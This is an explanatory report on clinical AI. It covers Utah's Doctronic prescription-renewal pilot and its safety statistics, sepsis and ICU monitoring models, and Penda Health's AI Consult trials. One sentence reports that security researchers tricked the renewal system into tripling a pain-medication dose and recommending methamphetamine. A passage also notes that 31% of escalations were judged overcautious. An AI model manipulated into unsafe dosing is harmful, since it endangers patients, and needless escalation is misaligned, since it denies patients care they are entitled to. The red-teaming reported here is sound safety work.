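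To request a renewal, a patient confirms that she is in Utah, names the medicine and a pharmacy, uploads her ID and a selfie, and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The agreement also calls for a photograph of the bottle or label, which the software compares with Surescripts, a national database of prescription records. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects or new symptoms. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illness, and whether she has had any blood tests she was due for.

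If her answers fit the guidelines, the system approves the renewal. It sends the case to a doctor if it finds conflicting information, such as a newer prescription at a different dose, or signs of a complication. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

### Three phases of supervision

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in stages.

| Phase | Cases | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
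| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| 3 | All later cases | A sample of 5–10% each month, plus escalated cases |

The signed text counts the first 250 patients overall. Later accounts, including the law firm Hooper Lundy's note *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), count them separately for each group of medicines. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to reach 250 in each of the nine groups before leaving phase one. This stricter count requires 2,250 renewals (9 × 250) with advance review and another 9,000 with review afterwards.

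Phase two has also become less clear. *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published by Fierce Healthcare about seven months after the launch, describes a plan to check 10% of cases in that phase instead of all of them.

At that point the pilot was still in phase one, with a doctor approving every renewal, so all the results published from the first five months come from supervised use. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* tells patients that "a human physician does not need to approve each individual renewal", but this describes how the program is meant to work eventually.

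### Where did the other requests go?

Doctronic's reports to the state cover 2,317 renewal requests from January to September 2026, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October. Nonalgorithmic repeats the figures but does not explain what happened to the more than 1,700 other requests.

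Escalation alone probably can't explain why so many requests didn't end in a renewal. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. If those shares applied to all 2,317 requests, it would have recommended about 1,670 renewals, but only 600 were completed. If those 600 were 72% of the cases the AI assessed, it assessed only about 830. Nearly 1,500 requests would then have ended earlier, perhaps because the drug was not on the list, the identity check failed or the patient gave up. These are guesses, but the reason matters because a patient who failed the identity check may have run out of tablets, while one who asked for an excluded drug may have lost only a few minutes.

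There were fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or fewer than 67 a month. If only completed renewals count towards the 2,250, phase one would take at least 34 months at that pace, even with demand spread evenly across the groups, and the agreement can last at most 24 months. For the whole list to reach unsupervised renewal under this agreement, Doctronic would have to handle many more renewals a month or the state would have to loosen its rule.

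### What 97% agreement measures

Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state's data sheet for the first five months shows that the 97% figure combines two rounds of review. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors agreed with the AI in 97% of recommended renewals.

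A second review that covers only disputed cases can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also checked the 91% of cases that the first doctors approved and objected to 5% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of all cases (0.91 × 0.95).

The 97% also leaves out the escalated cases. Doctors considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Applied to 1,000 requests, and assuming that these percentages cover every escalation, the five-month results look like this:

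| | First doctor would renew | First doctor would hold or investigate |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated (280) | 87 | 193 |

The first doctor judged that 258 requests needed attention, and the AI let 65 of them (25%) through. If the second doctor settles the disputed cases, the AI let through about 22 of 215 (10%). This miss rate is more informative than the agreement rate because most renewals are probably suitable. If 97 of every 100 requests were suitable, software that approved every request without reading it would also have a 97% agreement rate.

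Even a perfect score would not prove that the decisions were correct, because the reviewers based their judgments on the information the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic quotes a JAMA Internal Medicine article on this general problem: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Suppose the man from the potassium case goes home and asks Doctronic to renew his lisinopril, which is on the list. He feels well and does not mention his kidney disease. The AI approves the renewal, and a doctor who reads the same answers agrees. Both are wrong, because last week's blood test, in a hospital record neither has seen, shows a potassium of 6.1.

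The AI isn't always wrong when a doctor disagrees with it. The second doctor rejected most of the first doctor's requests for more information. An evaluator would need the full chart and the patient's later results to find out who was right.

Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state had earlier cited a higher figure, a match with doctors in more than 99% of cases, which critics noted was not peer-reviewed. The figure probably comes from a study in Doctronic's own proposal, which compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Treatment plans matched in 99.2% of those visits and the top diagnosis in 81%. This figure has less bearing on renewals because treating a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe.

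More worryingly, the later data include 13 reviewed renewals that raised safety concerns on which both doctors disagreed with the AI. Nonalgorithmic doesn't give the number reviewed. If it was 600, the rate was 2.2%, not far from the 3% disagreement implied by 97% agreement. The state has begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians.

### What no adverse events can show

In phase one, a doctor who stops an unsafe renewal prevents the harm it could have caused, so the absence of adverse events is evidence about the AI and the doctors together. Phase three removes the doctor from most cases, and the record so far provides little evidence about how safe the AI is in those cases.

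Some harm may also go unnoticed. The agreement requires Doctronic to report adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient whose kidneys fail slowly on an unsuitable dose may reach a hospital four months later, and staff there have no particular reason to tell Doctronic. After three months, the state said in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, which was a more careful statement than the company's claim.

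The number of renewals is also small. If one renewal in 500 caused serious harm and every case was detected, there would still be about a 30% chance (0.998⁶⁰⁰) of seeing no cases in 600 renewals.

### How much 250 clean cases prove

The same reasoning shows how much the staged review could establish even if it went perfectly. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

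*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Cases reviewed, no serious error found | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 (a 10% sample of phase two) | 3.0% |
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% |
| 1,000 (all of phase two) | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A 1.2% rate would mean 120 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals, and 0.3% would mean 30. These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. But 250 cases are too few to distinguish a very safe system from one that makes a serious error in 1 of every 100 renewals. Reviewing 10% of phase two renewals instead of all of them would make the upper limit for that phase ten times as high.

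The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only 60%, the limit after 250 clean cases rises from 1.2% to 2%. The calculation also assumes that the reviewed cases resemble the later ones, which could be untrue for several reasons.

Early results may not predict how the system performs for later users, because the first users chose to try an AI service. The state acknowledges an unknown self-selection bias. Suppose the system makes serious errors in 0.2% of simple cases and 5% of complicated ones. If 10% of cases are complicated, the overall rate is 0.7%. If the service becomes better known and that share reaches 40%, the rate triples to 2.1%, although the software has not changed. Cooperative early users also don't represent patients who lie. Axios reported that security researchers had tricked the system behind the renewal service into tripling a dose of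 pain medication and recommending methamphetamine. The state replied that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the risk to typical users and include hard stops against dispensing controlled substances.

The cardiovascular group contains 42 entries, including statins, omega-3 capsules and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. If only five of its first 250 renewals were for flecainide, five renewals without an error would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 45% for that drug. Separate counts for each group are much better than one count of 250 for the whole list, but a group's low error rate can still come mostly from common, mild drugs and reveal little about rare, dangerous ones. In its May memo, the state proposed removing flecainide and similar heart rhythm drugs, which would address the most serious cases.

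Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it overcautious. In the table of 1,000 requests, suppose a change released half of the 87 overcautious escalations but also 5% of the 193 justified ones. About ten more doubtful renewals would get through, in addition to the 22 that both doctors had questioned. The earlier clean cases would then have come from a version no longer in use. Doctronic could rerun stored cases through the new version, but this would not show how it questions patients, because their answers depend on what it asks. A substantial update should probably restart at least part of the count of clean cases.

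If any of this went wrong, phase three could easily miss it. If the system made ten serious errors in a month, a random 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample would have a 65% chance.

### Objections and replies

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), who had learned of the programme only after its launch, asked the state on 20 April to suspend it immediately. They argued that each renewal requires a new review of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without this review patients can stay on outdated treatment for years. According to State of Utah minutes, the board's chair, Alan Smith, said that an AI's interpretation is only as good as the history the patient gives. Drug Topics (2026) reported a complaint that Doctronic cannot measure blood pressure before it renews lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can.

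The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still checking every renewal. They invited the board to examine the agreement and escalation rates, and the AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board. The reply is a fair answer to the call for immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the objection to phase three, which concerns what happens when those checks stop.

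In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to oppose the later, unsupervised stage of renewals until independent evidence shows that it is safe. The College said that agreement rates alone cannot show this.

The state's better argument is that ordinary renewals aren't very careful either. Its memo describes covering clinicians who approve queues of requests with little individual review, and telehealth companies that renew prescriptions without earlier records. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file. The state also concedes that this comparison is weak because a pharmacist meets the patient, an emergency doctor can examine her, and past records matter most in long-term illness.

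The memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults lack a primary care provider, so requiring access to health records would exclude some of the people the service could help most. The office instead recommended that Doctronic offer to retrieve a patient's records or arrange a free telehealth visit, and record the reason if the patient declines both. It proposed stricter rules for certain drugs, such as requiring current laboratory results and regular doctor's visits for people taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

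The argument from access depends heavily on what patients would do without the service. Suppose the AI wrongly renews an extra 1% of prescriptions compared with a doctor. If 20% of people without a doctor would otherwise miss their medicine, the service does them more good than harm unless a wrong renewal is over 20 times as harmful as a gap in treatment. If 2% of people with a doctor would otherwise miss theirs, that threshold falls to two times. These percentages are invented, but they show why one average for all users could mislead. The company's co-founder Matt Pavelle cites 125,000 deaths a year from patients not taking their medicines, but that figure covers every reason for missing them, including cost, so it doesn't show how many deaths faster renewals would prevent.

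### What a fair comparison would measure

Nobody has yet compared Doctronic's renewals with ordinary ones. After three months, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that in October the state announced further AI pilots, in areas such as acne care and postpartum physical therapy, along with outside evaluators.

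A good comparison would randomly assign eligible patients to Doctronic or to their usual route, which for some means having no doctor. It would include everyone who asked for a renewal, even those who never finished. Reviewers who did not know which route a patient had taken would judge each decision against the full medical record, including recent blood tests. They would record unsuitable renewals, wrongful refusals and overdue tests that someone noticed. Over the following six to twelve months, the evaluators would track days without medicine, blood pressure or other signs that the condition was under control, and hospital admissions, using hospital and insurance records rather than relying on complaints to the company. They would report the results separately for people with and without a regular doctor.

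Such a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsuitable renewals from 1% to 2%. Doctronic received about that many requests in total in nine months.

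## Continuous patient monitoring and self-initiated action

Monitoring here means a system's watch over patients, as opposed to a hospital's surveillance of the system itself. A monitoring system starts its own checks, in one or more of these ways:

- Scheduled checks run at fixed intervals. The sepsis model sold by Epic, the EHR vendor, recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes.
- Event triggers start a check when something changes in the record, as the 02:10 potassium result did.
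- Device streams carry readings from bedside monitors, home blood pressure cuffs or wearables. The software needs a rule for how long a change must last before it counts, because a loose finger clip can look like a fall in oxygen.

An event trigger can't respond to an event that never happens. If ward staff forget to repeat a potassium test, no new result arrives to set off the trigger, and only a scheduled check will find the missed test.

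When a tool checks a clinician's work also matters. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, first considered running its AI Consult tool when a clinician sends the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The tool now runs whenever the clinician finishes typing in a field such as diagnosis or medications and moves on.

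After each check, the system decides whether to alert someone and whether to act, and these decisions need different thresholds. Suppose the potassium agent estimates a 10% chance of a real emergency. Paging the doctor makes sense, because nine needless pages take up perhaps twenty minutes of her time and the tenth may save a life. Starting emergency treatment on the same evidence would mean treating nine patients who didn't need it for every one who did. Nearly all the monitoring systems with published results only send alerts, and much less is known as a result about how well systems decide whether to act.

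### The arithmetic of alerts

Accuracy per answer, the usual score for a prompted tool, is a poor measure for monitoring because most checks concern patients who are fine. For example, if 20 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition, a system with a sensitivity of 80% flags 16 of them. If its specificity, the share of unaffected patients it does not flag, is 95%, it also flags 49 of the other 980. The system is right about 947 patients, so its accuracy is 94.7%, lower than the 98% that software would score if it never sent an alert.

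These measures are more useful:

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of affected patients whom the system flags | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Missed events | Affected patients whom it does not flag in time | 4 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of alerts that are correct | 16 of 65 (25%) |
| Alerts per patient-day | Alerts divided by patients times days watched | 0.065, with one check a day |
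| Lead time | Time from the alert to the event, or to the moment staff noticed anyway | Needs the clock times |

PPV depends on how common the condition is on the ward, as well as on the software. If 10% of patients had the condition, the same system would send 80 true alerts and 45 false ones, and its PPV would rise from 25% to 64%. A vendor's PPV from intensive care therefore won't hold on a general ward.

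Lead time can also be misleading, because it is measured only for the cases the system catches. A system that misses every fast-moving case may have a longer median lead time than one that catches some of them an hour ahead.

The example assumed one check a day. With hourly checks, and if the checks were independent, an unaffected patient would have a 0.95²⁴, or about 29%, chance of getting through a day without a false alert. The system would falsely flag the other 71%, or 694 of the 980 patients. To keep that share at 5%, each check would need a specificity of about 99.8%.

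In practice, repeated checks on the same patient are correlated, because the chart changes little from one hour to the next. A man whose potassium has been 6.1 for a year will set off the same alert every hour, while most other patients never set off any. If each check exactly repeated the last, the system would falsely flag the same 49 patients all day.

The system still sends about 1,176 false alerts a day (980 × 24 × 0.05), or 1.2 per patient-day, whether the checks are correlated or independent. But correlation affects how much a hospital gains by silencing repeats. If the system sends only the first alert for each patient, the daily total falls to 49 with perfectly correlated checks but only to 694 with independent ones. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many patients the system flagged as well as how many alerts it sent.

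### What hospitals learned from sepsis alerts

Hospitals have dealt with this problem longest in sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% increase in mortality for each hour treatment is delayed. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

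The 2021 University of Michigan study *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two thirds of the sepsis patients and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study, partly over when sepsis begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers calls Epic's definition, which is based on billing codes, imprecise.

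Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it to local data. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters were sepsis cases (the PPV), compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

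These figures count each hospital stay as one test, based on whether the score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began, but staff receive alerts one at a time. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the PPV fell to 2–4%. Staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one such case.

The sensitivity also needs correcting because, on Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If these cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of sepsis there (0.60 × 0.70) instead of 60%. Lead time is also shorter when measured to the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, such as an antibiotic order. At Oregon Health & Science University, the median fell from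 10.3 hours to 3.4 when measured this way.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the same 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where the untuned model ran without showing staff its scores.

| | One result per stay | Every prediction judged |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
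| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

They argue that the per-stay method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it counts only the eight hours before onset, so it leaves out earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis usually go home within hours, which leaves less time for a false alert.

When Tuttle and colleagues muted each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. This is a real danger, but the AUC may exaggerate it because it treats a muted hour as a missed warning even if the first alert had already brought a nurse to the bedside. A hospital could also allow new alerts during the muted period when the patient gets worse.

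The most encouraging results came from TREWS, an early warning system for sepsis developed at Johns Hopkins. In 2022, Adams, Henry and colleagues reported on its use with 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Their analysis focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had an adjusted in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest. But the study compared fast responses with slow or absent ones, rather than hospitals with and without the system. Clinicians may respond faster to patients with typical signs of sepsis, and the adjustment may not fully account for such differences between patients.

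Evidence on whether early warnings save lives is mixed. *Management and Prediction of Acute Pancreatitis Severity Using AI* describes a meta-analysis in which AI warning systems reduced deaths in hospital and within 30 days, although the pooled studies varied in their patients and outcomes. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a study of Korean hospitals, cites a Cochrane review that found no consistent benefit from combining conventional warning scores with rapid response teams. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* describes the prospective evidence on illness and death in that setting as limited.

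### Agents tested on recorded patients

Epic's model and TREWS produce a risk score. An agent can also read the chart, remember what it has reported and withhold alerts about known problems, which should reduce false and repeated alerts. So far, studies have tested this only on past records.

*A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed inpatient study of continuous monitoring. Its system, ICUGuardian, checks each intensive care patient every hour and keeps a running record of the patient's course. Fixed rules block repeat alerts unless a problem worsens or returns. The team replayed 100 past stays hour by hour, showing the system only what had happened up to that point. Its tasks included detecting 175 episodes of sepsis, kidney injury or other organ failure.

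| Method | Episodes detected | Alerts per detected episode |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 84.6% | 45.3 |
| Fixed thresholds, repeats silenced for 12 hours | 69.7% | 5.9 |
| Single agent using the same language model | 13.1% | about 10 |
| ICUGuardian | 71.4% | 2.6 |

ICUGuardian detected about as many episodes as the thresholds with silencing did, while raising fewer than half as many alerts. The single agent performed poorly even though it had calculators for the same criteria. It had no maintained record of the patient's course, so unless it chose to keep notes, it had to reconstruct the history every hour.

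Another task was to anticipate treatments such as ventilation or drugs to raise blood pressure. ICUGuardian anticipated 48 of 61 (79%), but 195 of its 271 alerts (72%) matched no qualifying treatment. Some of those alerts may still have been reasonable, since many coincided with an abnormal result. In seven of the 13 misses, it had recorded the abnormality but judged that the criteria for treatment were not yet met. Suppression of repeat alerts caused one miss. Across all its tasks, it sent 824 alerts in 317.5 patient-days, or 2.6 per patient-day, which would be about 52 a day in a full 20-bed unit.

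Three intensive care doctors reviewed 46 of the treatment alerts and judged the timing appropriate in 83% of their assessments. These alerts came a median of 4.8 hours before treatment, but all of them came more than an hour before it, so the median may not represent every alert. Yang and colleagues chose stays with many events, so the PPV would probably be lower in an ordinary unit. A replay also cannot show what would have happened if someone had acted on an alert.

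In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested Sentinel, an agent that reviews readings from patients' home blood pressure cuffs, oxygen sensors and scales. For each reading, it looks up the patient's history, drugs and recent contacts, then decides how soon someone should respond. The researchers all work for the company that built Sentinel. They describe it as deployed, but they ran this evaluation offline on past data, comparing Sentinel with the majority view of three clinicians on 467 readings.

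| | Urgent readings caught | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 88.5% | 63.9% |
| Fixed thresholds | 98.1% | 40.8% |
| Thresholds adapted to each patient | 18.3% | 46.3% |

The adapted thresholds failed because long-standing abnormal values came to count as normal. Once a potassium of 6.1 counts as normal, the software stops sending needless pages but no longer warns about a value that may still be dangerous.

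Sentinel's PPV looks high partly because the clinicians considered 22% of the readings urgent. If only 2% were urgent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 11%. The reference standard is also unreliable, since any two clinicians agreed on a reading's exact urgency only 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues report that Sentinel caught 97.5% of emergencies, compared with 60% for individual clinicians, but each clinician was tested on only five to nine emergencies. Two doctors later upheld or partly upheld all 17 of Sentinel's most extreme escalations, but they could read its reasoning as they judged, which may have influenced them.

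Earlier trials of home monitoring suggest that responding to a problem matters at least as much as detecting it. Kim and colleagues note that two large heart failure trials, Tele-HF and BEAT-HF, found no benefit from telemonitoring. In a later trial, TIM-HF2, doctors were on duty day and night to act on the readings, and deaths fell by 30%.

Other agents are at an earlier stage. In *An Agentic Multimodal Sensing Architecture for CT-Guided Wearable and Respiratory Monitoring*, Frimu-Pascu, Dobre and Olteanu (2026) combined measurements from 139 patients' lung scans with synthetic wearable data. Their prototype put 80% of the cases in its high-priority or high-uncertainty groups, which would not help a nurse decide whom to call first. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* describes an agent that would reassess surgical patients every 5 to 10 minutes, or 144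 to 288 times a day, and write its findings into the record. Even if each check had a specificity of 99.8%, 288 independent checks would falsely flag 44% of unaffected patients at least once a day.

### AI Consult in live clinics

AI Consult has the best evidence from live use of any language-model tool that starts its own checks. Each trigger only sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and returns a colour, so the tool isn't an agent in the strict sense. Green means no concerns, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Clinicians had to press a button to run an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

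The 2025 study ran from January to April at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it.

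This result also depended on Penda's work with its clinicians. During the first month, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then appointed peer champions, coached individuals and showed clinicians how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at 40% in the comparison group, where the tool ran silently.

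The doctors still found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last verdict on treatment was green. In three of the seven safety reports from the AI group, the tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative, and one of these involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. None of the seven reports showed the tool's advice causing harm.

OpenAI funded the study, chose the panel of doctors and took part in the analysis. The raters agreed only modestly and saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may reflect better records of the same care. About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it still felt unwell. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

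### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, June 2026) reports a trial that tested whether patients benefit from such a system. Researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Clinical officers train for a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of family doctors decided which cases were treatment failures. These included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths.

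Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08. Adjusting for clinic and clinician reversed the direction of the difference, giving an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08) in favour of the tool.

The likeliest reason is that the two groups attended different clinics. Because the trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, the mix came out uneven. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. Invented numbers for two clinics show how this can reverse a result:

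| | Control | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 20 of 500 failed (4.0%) | 45 of 1,500 failed (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 15 of 1,500 failed (1.0%) | 4 of 500 failed (0.8%) |
| Both clinics together | 35 of 2,000 (1.75%) | 49 of 2,000 (2.45%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where treatment fails more often. Adjusting for clinic removes most of this distortion, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate. In the trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this agreement is weaker support than it appears.

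Even the adjusted result is compatible with no effect. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial found no sign that the tool caused harm, but it was too small to rule out rare harms.

The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in 284 cases. The advice was mostly good, but much of its potential value was lost because clinicians often didn't follow it fully. The review couldn't measure missed events, because it included only cases where the tool had raised a red alert.

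### Why better decisions may not show up in two weeks

The panel also rated 2,000 sets of notes from the trial, and clinicians with AI Consult had higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71). Fuller notes may again explain some of this difference. But real improvements in care could also leave the 14-day result unchanged.

Most errors have no visible effect that soon. The figures in the 2025 study imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered still felt unwell a week later. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care conditions get better without treatment. If clinicians' errors cause half of the treatment failures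 and the tool prevents 13% of that half, the failure rate would fall from 2.00% to 1.87%. Detecting that change would take about half a million patients, using the trial's allowance for patients who share a clinician.

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. Confirming a reduction of the size they estimated would take about 40,000 patients by the same method. Co-author Bilal Mateen puts the number at 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. The paper's estimate of more than 100,000 is for hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer than treatment failures.

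Better decisions can make short-term outcomes look worse. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). If a clinician rightly refuses an antibiotic, the patient may be dissatisfied and come back three days later, and the trial could count that return as a treatment failure.

The way clinicians used the tool could also have diluted its effect. Penda had actively coached them in the earlier study, but the trial added no incentives to follow the tool's advice. The trial also started only four days after that study ended, so any control clinicians who had used AI Consult before may have kept the habits it taught them.

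Other benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, she listened to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had sent him home, his case would have counted as a treatment failure in a trial like this one only if the defect had caused problems or been discovered within 14 days.

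## Connecting several data systems

In the invented Utah case, a more careful AI would probably still have renewed the man's lisinopril. A connection to the hospital's laboratory, which had his potassium of 6.1 on file, could have prevented the mistake.

CHAI describes crossing system boundaries as a major part of an agent's value, and recommends testing agents, where possible, in a simulation that includes the EHR and every relevant outside system, such as wearables, voice calls with patients and external documents. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* also concludes that an agent's effectiveness depends on the data it takes in. Consumer products are also being connected to more data. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (23 July 2026) announced that US users can connect Apple Health and supported medical records to the chatbot. Users choose what to connect, so two people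 with the same illness may get answers based on very different data.

### The systems and their interfaces

A clinical agent may need data from seven kinds of system, and FHIR is only one of the ways to reach them.

| System | What it holds | Common route | What the agent could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHR | Notes, diagnoses, drug lists, orders | FHIR or the vendor's own interface | Draft or place an order |
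| Laboratory | Results, comments on sample quality | HL7 version 2 (an older message format), or FHIR through the EHR | Order or cancel a test |
| Imaging | Scans and reports | DICOM, the standard for medical images | Request a scan |
| Pharmacy | Prescriptions and supplies | Electronic prescribing networks | Send or cancel a prescription |
| Scheduling | Appointments | FHIR or the vendor's own interface | Book or move a visit |
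| Insurance claims | Billed diagnoses, procedures and drugs | Insurers' interfaces | Request prior authorisation |
| Wearables | Heart rate, activity, sleep | The manufacturer's interface or a phone's health app | Usually nothing |

Each route involves some translation. FHIR gives every laboratory result the same overall structure, but a hospital can label a measurement with its own local code instead of an international one. An agent that searches for the international code will find nothing, even though the connection works.

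### Why the number of connections misleads

CHAI's testing framework counts the types of wearable and remote monitoring device that an agent integrates. The metric comes from a prototype called REMONI, which combines vital signs, movement data from a wearable and video of the patient. CHAI reports no minimum number. The count is meant to help evaluators judge whether an agent receives the data its task requires. This is sensible to check, but the count alone can't establish it. For example, an agent that monitors potassium could score well by integrating five types of wearable, yet be unable to do its task because it has no laboratory feed.

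The count also does not distinguish reading from writing. An agent with read-only access to six systems has more connections than one that reads laboratory results and places drug orders, but the second can do more direct harm.

Several connected systems may also hold copies of the same information. The EHR, the hospital's data warehouse and the patient's phone app can all show a potassium of 6.4 because all three copied it from the laboratory. If somebody swapped two patients' samples, the agent will find the wrong value in three places and may mistake the agreement for confirmation.

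Each connection can also fail. If seven systems are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, all seven are available only 96.6% of the time (0.995⁷). That leaves about 25 hours a month when at least one is down, compared with 3.6 hours for a single system.

### What to record instead

A hospital would learn more from a short record of each connection. For the potassium agent, it might look like this, with invented entries:

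| | Laboratory | Hospital drug chart | Outside pharmacy | Home wearable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Read results, order a repeat | Read, draft a pause | Read | Read |
| Age of data when used | 1 minute | Up to 4 hours | 1 to 3 days | Up to 1 day |
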